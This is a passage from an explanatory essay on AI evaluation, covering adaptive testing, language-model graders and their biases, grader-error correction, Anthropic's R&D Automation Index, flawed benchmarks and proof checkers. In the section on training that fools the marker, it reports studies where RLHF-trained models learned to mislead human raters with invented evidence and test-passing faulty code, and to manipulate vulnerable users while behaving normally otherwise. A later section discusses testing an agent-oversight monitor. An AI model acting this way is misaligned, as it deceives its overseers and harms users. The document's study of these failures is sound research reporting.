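The programs can play matching pennies, for example. Two players choose heads or tails at the same time, and one of them wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player does well by predicting the opponent and being hard to predict. A computer generates a population of random programs, lets them play, and then makes the successful ones more likely to appear as opponents. If r is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the population changes, a program's new weight is

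r × (its old probability) + (1 − r) × (its score).

The computer then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two programs start with a probability of 0.5 each and score 0.8 and 0.2. With r = 0.5, their new probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35. The calculation never uses human performance.

In *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues accept that nobody can compute the full procedure, and that it would take far too long even with shortcuts. They suggest using a rating system like Elo in chess, which estimates the strength of many players from a limited number of games.

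Ratings would not fix everything, because "better than" does not always put programs in a consistent order. In one of the researchers' examples, one program beats a second and the second beats a third, but the first and third are evenly matched. A program with a source of truly random numbers wins half its games of matching pennies in the long run without any skill. Winning such a tournament also shows only that a program is good at one game.

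### Choosing the most informative question

An examiner with a large stock of questions can choose the next one using adaptive testing, a well-established method in psychology that bases each choice on the answers so far.

Let θ be the test-taker's ability and b the difficulty of a question, measured on the same scale. In a common model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

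If a question matches the test-taker's ability, the probability of a correct answer, P, is 0.5. If it is three units too easy, P is about 0.95. The information from an answer is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for the matched question and about 0.045 for the easy one, so one matched question gives as much information as between five and six easy ones. A question that is three units too hard is as uninformative as the easy one, because the examiner can predict the failure.

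The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce it to 0.5, the examiner needs total information of 4, which takes 16 matched questions or about 89 easy ones. Because the ability is unknown at first, an adaptive test starts with a guess, then moves to harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes.

The same model shows why a saturated benchmark is of little use. If all its questions are five units too easy for the best models, P is about 0.993 and each answer provides less than 0.007 units of information. A thousand of these questions provide about as much information as 27 well-matched ones.

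Adaptive testing needs questions of known difficulty, usually estimated from earlier test-takers' results. Those results can't show how hard a question is if everyone has failed it, which is a serious limitation when testing a system that may be more capable than people.

The model also assumes that anyone who can answer hard questions will almost always answer easy ones. Hernández-Orallo gives an example that doesn't fit this assumption well. GPT-3 could write convincing news articles, but when asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it answered Queen Elizabeth I. An adaptive test that had already moved on to harder questions might never reveal this kind of mistake.

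### A tester weaker than the system it tests

Hernández-Orallo describes two ways to use the adaptive machine judges he proposes. In one, called "Turing testing", the judge questions a person and a machine that imitates people, and it learns from finding out whether its verdict was right.

"Adversarial testing" leaves out the person and the imitation. The tester looks for the questions that reveal most about the system's ability, while the system tries to get a good score. These are questions that the system has about an even chance of answering correctly, or ones that produce surprises, such as a failure on a question that should have been easy. The tester's goal isn't simply to make the system fail, since it could do that by asking impossible questions. Looking for surprises could catch mistakes like GPT-3's, but only if the tester can reliably tell which questions should be easy.

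Hernández-Orallo thinks a tester can be less able than the system it tests, partly because a program can generate a pattern at random and then check whether the system has found it. For example, a program can multiply two very large prime numbers and give the system the product to factor. It can mark the answer because it already has the factors, even if it could never have found them from the product.

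The program can do this because it builds the question from the answer. That is much harder for questions about everyday life, and Hernández-Orallo accepts that it is difficult to give a tester a good enough grasp of ordinary physics or psychology.

A more intelligent tester would still have an advantage. In their work on recursive tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues called the interrogator's role the most demanding and recommended highly intelligent interrogators to make a test more efficient. This is consistent with his later argument because, although a simple tester can mark the questions it has built, a clever one is likely to need fewer questions to find a weakness.

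People have often stayed involved in attempts to automate this work. For the benchmark SWAG, a program wrote wrong endings, meant to fool machines, for descriptions of video scenes, and people checked that the endings did not fool humans as well. For another benchmark, Adversarial NLI, people used a language model to help write questions that were easy for humans but fooled the model. A third group of researchers had the idea of rewording questions without changing their logic. According to Hernández-Orallo, the language models of the time did no better than random guessing on the reworded questions.

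### Rating the demands of a task

The earlier tests derive difficulty from the length of a program or from the results of previous test-takers. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate how much each question demands of a set of general abilities. They wrote rubrics that describe the levels of demand, and a language model uses these to rate the questions. A question about a rare disease might demand a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, while a logic puzzle might do the opposite. A question's ratings do not depend on which systems have tried it, so they stay the same when a better model comes out.

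Zhou and colleagues rated the questions in a collection of common benchmarks and called the result the ADeLe battery. The ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. If the questions in a reasoning benchmark also demand a lot of specialist knowledge, a system may score low because it lacks that knowledge. If the questions all demand about the same level of reasoning, the benchmark will not separate systems well above that level.

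Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to build an assessor, a program that predicts whether a system will answer a particular question correctly. They add a rating for how hard the answer is to guess, since a weak system can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. They report high predictive power on new questions, including those from new tasks and benchmarks.

This is a better check than the one available in the Q-learning trial, because researchers can compare each prediction with what the system does without first agreeing on how intelligent the system is. But accurate predictions do not prove that a scale measures the ability it is named after. For example, a rating for reasoning might predict failures because the questions with high ratings happen to be long. People would have to look for such explanations, perhaps by shortening the questions and checking whether the predictions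 still held.

The levels also need a meaning that does not depend on the wording of a rubric. The 2026 proposal by Romero and colleagues gives them one by tying them to the world's population, but human results can support such a scale only up to a point. Level 10 in base 10 means that one person in ten billion could answer, so the expected number of such people in the world is less than one. A higher level would have to rest on something other than human performance.

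### What people still decide

Somebody has to choose which abilities get a scale, and Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, doubts that researchers are good at this. He argues that they have too often invented artificial tasks from their intuitions about intelligence, and that this approach has a poor record in AI. His criticism applies well to the C-test, since a simple program turned out to be able to continue a series of letters.

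Hawkins would test whether a system can do real work reliably. He proposes, among other tests, training a system only on material that predates the original Bitcoin paper, giving it the earlier research that the paper built on, and seeing whether it can produce something equivalent. The cut-off keeps the system from repeating a paper it has already seen.

He also suggests simulating an office job in which the system processes documents by a set of rules. In a few cases the rules conflict, and the system has to ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. A program could generate thousands of these cases and record where it put the conflicts. But a person has to decide that noticing a conflict is an important part of the job.

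A person also decides how much help the system gets. In the easiest version of the task, the instructions say which rules may conflict and how to handle the conflict. In the hardest version, they only tell the system to follow the job manual. The two versions can use the same documents, but only the hardest shows whether the system can spot the conflict by itself.

Tests like these are relevant to work, but they cover only the jobs that somebody thought to include. Legg and Hutter avoided this gap by including every environment that a computer can simulate, but most of the score then came from environments too small to matter to anyone. Making a test both broad and relevant requires choosing which tasks matter and how much each should count. People have to make those choices because the mathematics doesn't determine them, though a program can then apply them.

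## Using language models to mark answers

When a program sets thousands of tasks, someone or something has to mark thousands of answers. If each answer is a number or a letter from a list of options, a few lines of code can compare it with the right one. But an essay, a treatment plan or a translation has no single correct wording, so the marker has to read and judge it. Since 2023, researchers have often given this job to a model grader, a language model that marks another model's work. Model graders are much faster and cheaper than experts, and they don't get tired. They also make systematic mistakes, so an assessor has to find out how far to trust their marks.

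### How model grading works

The assessor first chooses between a rubric and pairwise comparison. With a rubric, the grader receives a question, one answer and a list of criteria, and checks whether the answer meets each one. For medical advice, a rubric might award five points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and deduct three for giving a wrong dose. In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or marks a tie.

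A rubric gives each system its own score, but someone has to work out in advance what a good answer contains. Pairwise comparison avoids this and suits tasks like writing a joke, where it is easier to choose the funnier of two than to list what makes a joke funny. However, it only ranks the answers, so one can win even if both are wrong.

Graders can be influenced by which answer comes first, so the assessor runs each comparison twice and swaps the answers the second time. An answer wins only if the grader chooses it both times. If the grader picks whichever answer comes first in both rounds, the assessor records a tie. This stops the bias from favouring either system, but a strongly biased grader will produce many ties and little information.

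People then mark a sample of the same answers. Ideally, at least two people mark each one to show how much people agree with one another, because the grader can't be expected to agree with them much more than that. They should mark without seeing the grader's marks, which might influence them.

Finally, the assessor measures how often the grader agrees with the people and corrects for chance. The usual measure is

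κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a person and the grader each pass 90% of the answers. Even if their decisions were unrelated, both would pass 81% of the answers and both would fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is only 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. Reporting only the 85% agreement would make this grader sound much better than it is.

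### How well graders agree with experts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that made model grading popular, also reported 85% agreement, but in much more favourable conditions. The researchers collected answers from several models to 80 questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. They asked people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers, and gave the same pairs to GPT-4. The last two columns of the table correct for the agreement expected from random guessing.

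| Verdicts included | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | κ, GPT-4 and a person | κ, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Only clear preferences | 85% | 81% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. The 85% figure overstates the agreement, though, because it excludes every pair on which the person or GPT-4 had no clear preference, including those on which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the swap. When Zheng and colleagues showed people some of GPT-4's verdicts that contradicted their own, they called these verdicts reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their minds in 34%. They may have missed things that GPT-4 picked up, or they may have given up correct verdicts because its explanations were fluent. People should therefore mark the sample before seeing the model's verdicts.

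By 2025, researchers were testing graders on professional work. For HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, 262 doctors helped write the marking criteria. A grader based on GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' decisions more than the average doctor did in five of the seven subject areas. In PaperBench, another OpenAI benchmark, AI agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, and rubrics split each attempt into many small requirements. The best grader had an F1 score of 0.83 against expert marks. These are good results, but in both cases people had already done much of the thinking by deciding what the graders should look for.

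Automatic graders did somewhat worse when they had to judge a whole piece of work. For OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare the finished work, such as reports and presentations. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. Although the gap was small, OpenAI did not consider the grader reliable enough to replace the experts. Expert judgement is also an imperfect standard, because experts often disagree about which of two pieces of professional work is better.

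Graders have more trouble when an answer sounds right but contains a mistake that only careful work would reveal. JudgeBench, presented in 2025, consists of pairs of answers that are hard to judge, with only one objectively correct answer in each pair. A grader that guessed would be right half the time. GPT-4o was right about 57% of the time, while o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, was right about 75% of the time. Today's models would probably do better on the same pairs, but they also have to mark answers from stronger models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

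A language model marks answers much more accurately when it has a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to mathematics questions, and it misjudged 14 of 20. When they had it solve each problem first and then use its own solution as a reference, it misjudged only three. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own, but the wrong answers it was marking had misled it. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that a small model with good human-written references agreed with people better than a much stronger model with machine-written references, so better models can't fully replace someone who knows the right answer.

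The limits of automatic marking also affect what assessors can conclude about AI progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, examines how quickly the company's models are improving. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can mark, and might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and make up much of the work that people do for a living.

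### Position, length and a model's own work

Graders make some predictable mistakes, which researchers can measure by changing only one thing about an answer. To test the effect of position, Zheng and colleagues ran one model twice on each question to produce pairs of very similar answers, then had graders judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs. An early version of Anthropic's Claude did so for only 24% and usually chose whichever answer came first. This is a hard test because the answers are so similar, but an assessor comparing the best systems will meet many such pairs.

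An answer's length can also affect how language models mark it. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which gave no new information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told a model to answer either briefly or at length, and had a grader compare these answers with the model's usual ones. Its win rate was 23% when it was told to be brief and 64% when it was told to answer at length. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 42% and 52%.

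Some of the preference for longer answers may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful detail. The padded lists added no useful detail, and GPT-4 usually didn't prefer them. The 41-point swing in the second experiment shows that a developer could raise a model's score considerably by making it wordier, but not that the grader was wrong every time it chose a longer answer.

A grader's preference for its own work is harder to establish, because a strong model may write better answers than its rivals and deserve higher marks. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people gave it, and Claude about 25 points higher, but they had too little data to be sure of the cause. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to recognise their own summaries more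 accurately. The more accurately a model recognised its summaries, the more it favoured them, which suggests that the preference depends partly on recognising the text and not only on its quality.

### Mistakes that graders share

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows that graders also give higher marks to other models that resemble them, so using a different company's model as the grader isn't a sufficient precaution.

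Goel and colleagues first measure how similar two models are. Accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure, a version of κ, subtracts the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. A positive score means that two models agree more than their accuracy alone would explain.

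They then took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions in 14 fields, and put each one to 39 models in two forms. The researchers used the multiple-choice form, which had known answers, to measure accuracy and resemblance. In the other form, the models wrote free-text answers, which nine graders marked right or wrong without a reference answer. Every grader tended to give higher marks to the models that resembled it more, with an average correlation of 0.84.

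Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher marks and may also resemble a capable grader more closely. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader, but remained statistically significant for all nine. The lowest values came from some of the larger graders, so a more capable grader may reduce the problem without removing it. The models date from 2024, and the effects may differ in size for current ones.

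This can lead a grader to rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and Llama had scored 51%.

These figures also give a rough idea of how many wrong answers the grader accepted. If each model was as accurate in free text as on the multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model gave 41 correct answers in every 100. The grader accepted 71, so even if it accepted all the correct ones, it must also have accepted 30 of the 59 wrong ones, or about half. For Llama, the same calculation gives 16 out of 49, or about a third. The grader was therefore more lenient with the related model's mistakes, probably because it would have made many of them itself.

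Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. This is a problem for assessing AGI, because the most capable graders may overlook the same mistakes that the most capable test-takers make.

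### Why more graders may not help

Adding more graders greatly improves accuracy if their mistakes are unrelated. If each grader marks 80% of answers correctly, the majority verdict of three will be right about 90% of the time, and the majority verdict of nine about 98%, because most of them are unlikely to be wrong about the same answer.

Now suppose that 10% of the answers contain a mistake that every grader overlooks. If each grader is still right 80% of the time overall, it must be right on about 89% of the other answers. The majority of three is then right about 87% of the time. Adding more graders raises this towards 90% but never above it, because they all accept the same bad answers. An assessor who saw a hundred graders accept one of those answers would probably be very confident in the wrong mark.

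The same problem affects average scores. If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of ρ, then k graders are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, nine graders are worth 1.8 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only two. Condrey's detector had this weakness, because its two Claude models both tended to answer "AI" on short texts.

Choosing graders that make different mistakes helps more. An assessor could combine a language model with a person, or with a program that runs the code or checks the arithmetic. A second language model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's, and the assessor needs some answers whose correct marks are known to find that out.

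### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If the assessor knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the overall result. In marking, a grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If p is the true share of correct answers, the grader will accept

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

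Rearranging this gives the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers, and it accepts 62% of a system's answers overall. If it rejects 80% of wrong answers, the system's true accuracy is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42/0.70, or 60%. If it rejects only 60% of wrong answers, the true accuracy is 0.22/0.50, or 44%.

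Out of 1,000 answers, the first system gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The grader accepts 540 of the correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones, for a total of 620. The second system gets 440 right and 560 wrong. The grader accepts 396 of the correct answers and 224 of the wrong ones, which also totals 620. Both systems get the same score, although their accuracy differs by 16 percentage points.

Specificity tends to fall on harder questions, because a wrong answer is more difficult to spot when the grader doesn't know the right one. An assessor might measure a specificity of 80% on school mathematics, where experts can easily supply the ground truth, and then use the same grader on university mathematics, where its specificity is only 60%. The corrected score would be 60% instead of 44%, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. To avoid this, the assessor needs some ground truth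 for questions as difficult as those in the test.

The answers used to check the grader should also come from the system under test, or at least from one like it. In the Qwen example, the same grader accepted about half of the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers and a third of Llama's on the same questions. Using a specificity measured on Llama's answers would therefore have made the Qwen model look better than it was.

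A small sample of answers whose correctness is known leaves a lot of uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. If experts find 50 wrong answers and the grader rejects 40 of them, the best estimate of its specificity is 80%, but the true value could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. If the grader accepts 62% of all answers, the corrected result could then be anywhere from about 53% to 65%, even if the assessor knew the sensitivity exactly. The assessor can narrow this range only by adding to the sample of known answers, not by marking more answers with the same grader.

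The formula divides by zero if a grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. Such a grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, for example 70% of each, so its marks give no information about the system, however many there are.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude was doing. It published the result, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This is an example of using machines to assess what machines can do, on work that matters more than benchmark questions.

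According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages and other documents.

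| Level of automation | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL3 (collaborates) or higher | More than 90% |
| AL4 (leads) | 26% |
| AL5 (fully autonomous) | 0% |

The share at AL4 was below 1% in February. Anthropic calls the index a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that this kind of measurement has no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate work done by AI is risky. Anthropic also expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow development.

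Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's post, says outsiders could validate the index only if companies used a common method and either a third party or another company's model checked the model that does the rating. The work on shared mistakes suggests that a third party would be better, since another company's model may misread the same records in the same way.

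The correction formula shows how much such a check could change the measured share of 26%. Suppose the rater recognises 90% of the work that Claude really leads. If it also correctly rejects 95% of the rest, the true share is about 25%. If it correctly rejects only 85%, the true share is about 15%. The index could also be too low. If the rater recognises only 70% of the work Claude leads and almost never applies the label wrongly, the true share is about 36%.

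The increase since February is better supported than the exact level. If the rater wrongly applied the label "leads" to 15% of the work that Claude didn't lead, it would have given that label to at least about 15% of all work in February, when Claude led hardly anything. It gave it to less than 1%. So if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, and the rater was equally accurate each time, false labels can explain very little of the increase. Equal accuracy is the weaker assumption, because as people hand more work to Claude, more of the records may be Claude's own summaries, and a rater might credit Claude with decisions that a person made in an unrecorded conversation.

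Even a perfectly accurate index would be indirect evidence of ability, because it measures who does the work, not how difficult the work is or how well it turns out. Anthropic could raise the figure without changing the model by giving Claude many more routine tasks. The figure could also understate Claude's ability, since managers may keep work from a model that could do it. The 26% at AL4 describes work at one company under human supervision, which is far from the abilities in most definitions of AGI.

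Aguilera Briones's audit is meant to expose positions like Anthropic's. The company built the system being measured, chose the method, supplied the rater and announced the result. A high figure could help it sell Claude, and also supports the argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies should slow down. This is a good reason to want someone else to check the figure, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

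### Who judges the judge

Another judge can check a language model's marks, but that judge seems to need checking too, and this chain of checks has no obvious end. If the judge is a second model, someone has to check that model. If the judges are experts, they may disagree with one another, as they did in almost three in ten of the GDPval comparisons. A third expert can settle the disagreements, but someone could then ask why that expert is right.

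Outside review has the same difficulty. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. METR's assessment, which began separately, suggests how this might work. METR received about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. It looked at how fast the models were improving and how much of the acceleration was due to AI, so it did not check the index's ratings.

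METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. These may be good reasons, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its work, but they do give it access to their models, and someone else still needs to check its judgement.

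Researchers can check a judge against outcomes instead of against another judge, just as anyone can check yesterday's weather forecast without an expert. They can ask the judge which of two programs is correct and then run both, or ask it which experiment will succeed and then do the experiment. JudgeBench works like this, since each of its pairs contains one answer already known to be correct. A judge that does well on enough such cases deserves some trust, even if nobody understands how it reaches its verdicts.

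An assessor can also plant mistakes, so that the right verdicts are known in advance. Anthropic's figures for the oversight of its AI agents show why this is useful. An automatic monitor checks the agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Mint. The low rate might mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong, or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. Another automatic system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People see about 50 of these, too few to show which explanation is right. Park says it would help to publish how many known malfunctions the monitor catches and to have outsiders try to get past it. If someone planted 200 harmful actions and the monitor stopped 180, its sensitivity to actions of that kind would be about 90%.

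The R&D Automation Index could be tested against outcomes too. Anthropic could pick some tasks at random before anyone starts them, record every human contribution during the work, and then check whether the rater's labels match the record. It could also take some tasks of a kind the rater labels "leads", give Claude only a general instruction for each, and count how many it completes. This second test would measure ability more directly than reading old messages does.

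People still have to decide which outcomes to use, and a convenient outcome may be a poor measure. A program can pass all its tests and still be so badly written that no company would want it. Some outcomes come too late, as with cancer screening. In other cases there is no outcome to wait for. No later event will show which of two translations of a sonnet is better, so the assessor can only compare the grader's judgments with those of readers.

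A grader's record also covers only the kinds of work on which someone has checked it. A grader that is reliable on problems experts can solve may have much lower specificity on problems they can't, for the same reason that its specificity falls between school and university mathematics. Proof checkers can establish whether answers to some of those harder problems are correct, and in a debate two models point out each other's mistakes to a less capable judge. Without such methods, an assessor can't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepts, and so can't use the correction formula.

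## Assessing work that people cannot check unaided

Checking a model that grades answers requires some answers whose correct marks are already known. People usually supply those marks, but on the hardest benchmarks they now get many of them wrong.

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The AI had found mistakes that expert reviewers had missed, and people then went through the collection themselves and decided which of the flagged errors were real. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the organisation corrected 135 problems in June and removed another 12, together 42% of the original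 350.

Errors in an answer key matter most near the top of the scale. If the key is wrong for 10% of questions, a system that answers everything correctly scores 90%. A system that scores 95% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it saw them in training. An assessor who doesn't know about the errors would rank that system above the one that answered everything correctly.

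Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, has a similar problem. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The benchmark's own team estimated that about 18% of the answers in these subjects were disputed. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. The official answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this element, and it may not behave like a noble gas.

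Programming benchmarks still depend on human judgment, because people decide what the tests demand even though a program runs them. The audit of SWE-bench Verified that Landgrebe and Smith cite found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered. Useful Machines notes that OpenAI chose those problems because its model o3 did not solve them consistently, so the percentage can't be applied to all 500 problems in the benchmark. Even if the other 362 had no serious flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. A faultless programmer who failed all the flawed problems would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

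OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but the company later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer tasks are broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that the tasks came from real software projects, which left some of them too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests accepted a solution only if it gave parts of the program the same names as the original did, and the task description did not mention those names.

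### Too few people to compare with

Long tasks pose a different problem because someone has to find out how long they take a person. METR describes a system by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or longer, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

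If a system completed three of the five longest tasks, for example, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Adding 50 tasks of 16 hours each, and having three people attempt every one, would take 2,400 hours of skilled labor, more than most people work in a year. By the time the results came in, developers might have released a model that needed even longer tasks to test it.

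### Training that fools the marker

Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't spot a mistake, the model gets the same reward for a convincing wrong answer as for a correct one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people mark a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback, allowing three to ten minutes for each answer. The tasks were answering questions about a long text and writing programs. Training made people approve more answers but did not make the model more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The trained models picked or invented evidence to support wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests a hurried marker was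 likely to try.

These models were small and the markers had little time, but nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that a model could learn to manipulate easily influenced users even when they made up only 2% of the total. It behaved normally with the rest, so an assessor who sampled a few conversations would probably have missed the manipulation.

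A marker's specificity can therefore fall even if the marker does not change, which is another reason to measure specificity on answers from the system under test.

### Proof checkers

Mathematicians already have more work to check than they can manage. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, written by an unpublished model. According to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, two or three human referees reviewed each question in First Proof, a test in which AI systems tried to solve ten hard problems. At that rate OpenAI's manuscripts would need roughly 1,400 to 2,200 referee reports.

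A proof checker can take over a referee's search for gaps in the logic. A person or a model writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It applies the same checks throughout, however long the proof is and however confident the author sounds. Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that results without one could contain errors.

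A proof checker's kernel could have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. This makes a second proof checker much more useful than a second language model, which may share the first model's mistakes.

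But a proof checker only establishes that the proof proves the formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement matches what people meant. For example, one conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A careless author might formalise it as "for every number N, there are primes p and q larger than N that differ by at most two". This version allows p and q to be the same prime, so it follows from the fact, known since antiquity, that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof even though the conjecture would still be open.

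OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows why the exact statement matters. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that they can. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company claims to have proved statements C and D in the official description, and that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify the argument. Both statements allow an outside force to act on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a breakdown with no outside force, which is a different result, though a headline could describe both in the same words.

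An assessor also has to check that the written proof and the formal one match. OpenAI published a paper alongside the Lean code, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two. At Lemma 8.6, OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, so the code does not establish that the paper is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, still thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result therefore looks sound, but people who read OpenAI's paper may learn a flawed argument for it.

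In another case, people checked the statement of a problem but did not claim to understand the proof. OpenAI announced in October that a model had solved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use to describe fundamental forces has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists confirmed that the Lean statement matched the problem. The code was about a million lines long. The physicists said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released when they gave their verdict in November.

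The most thorough check so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, and he admitted that he did not yet understand all of it. The day after, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. They based their verdict on four checks:

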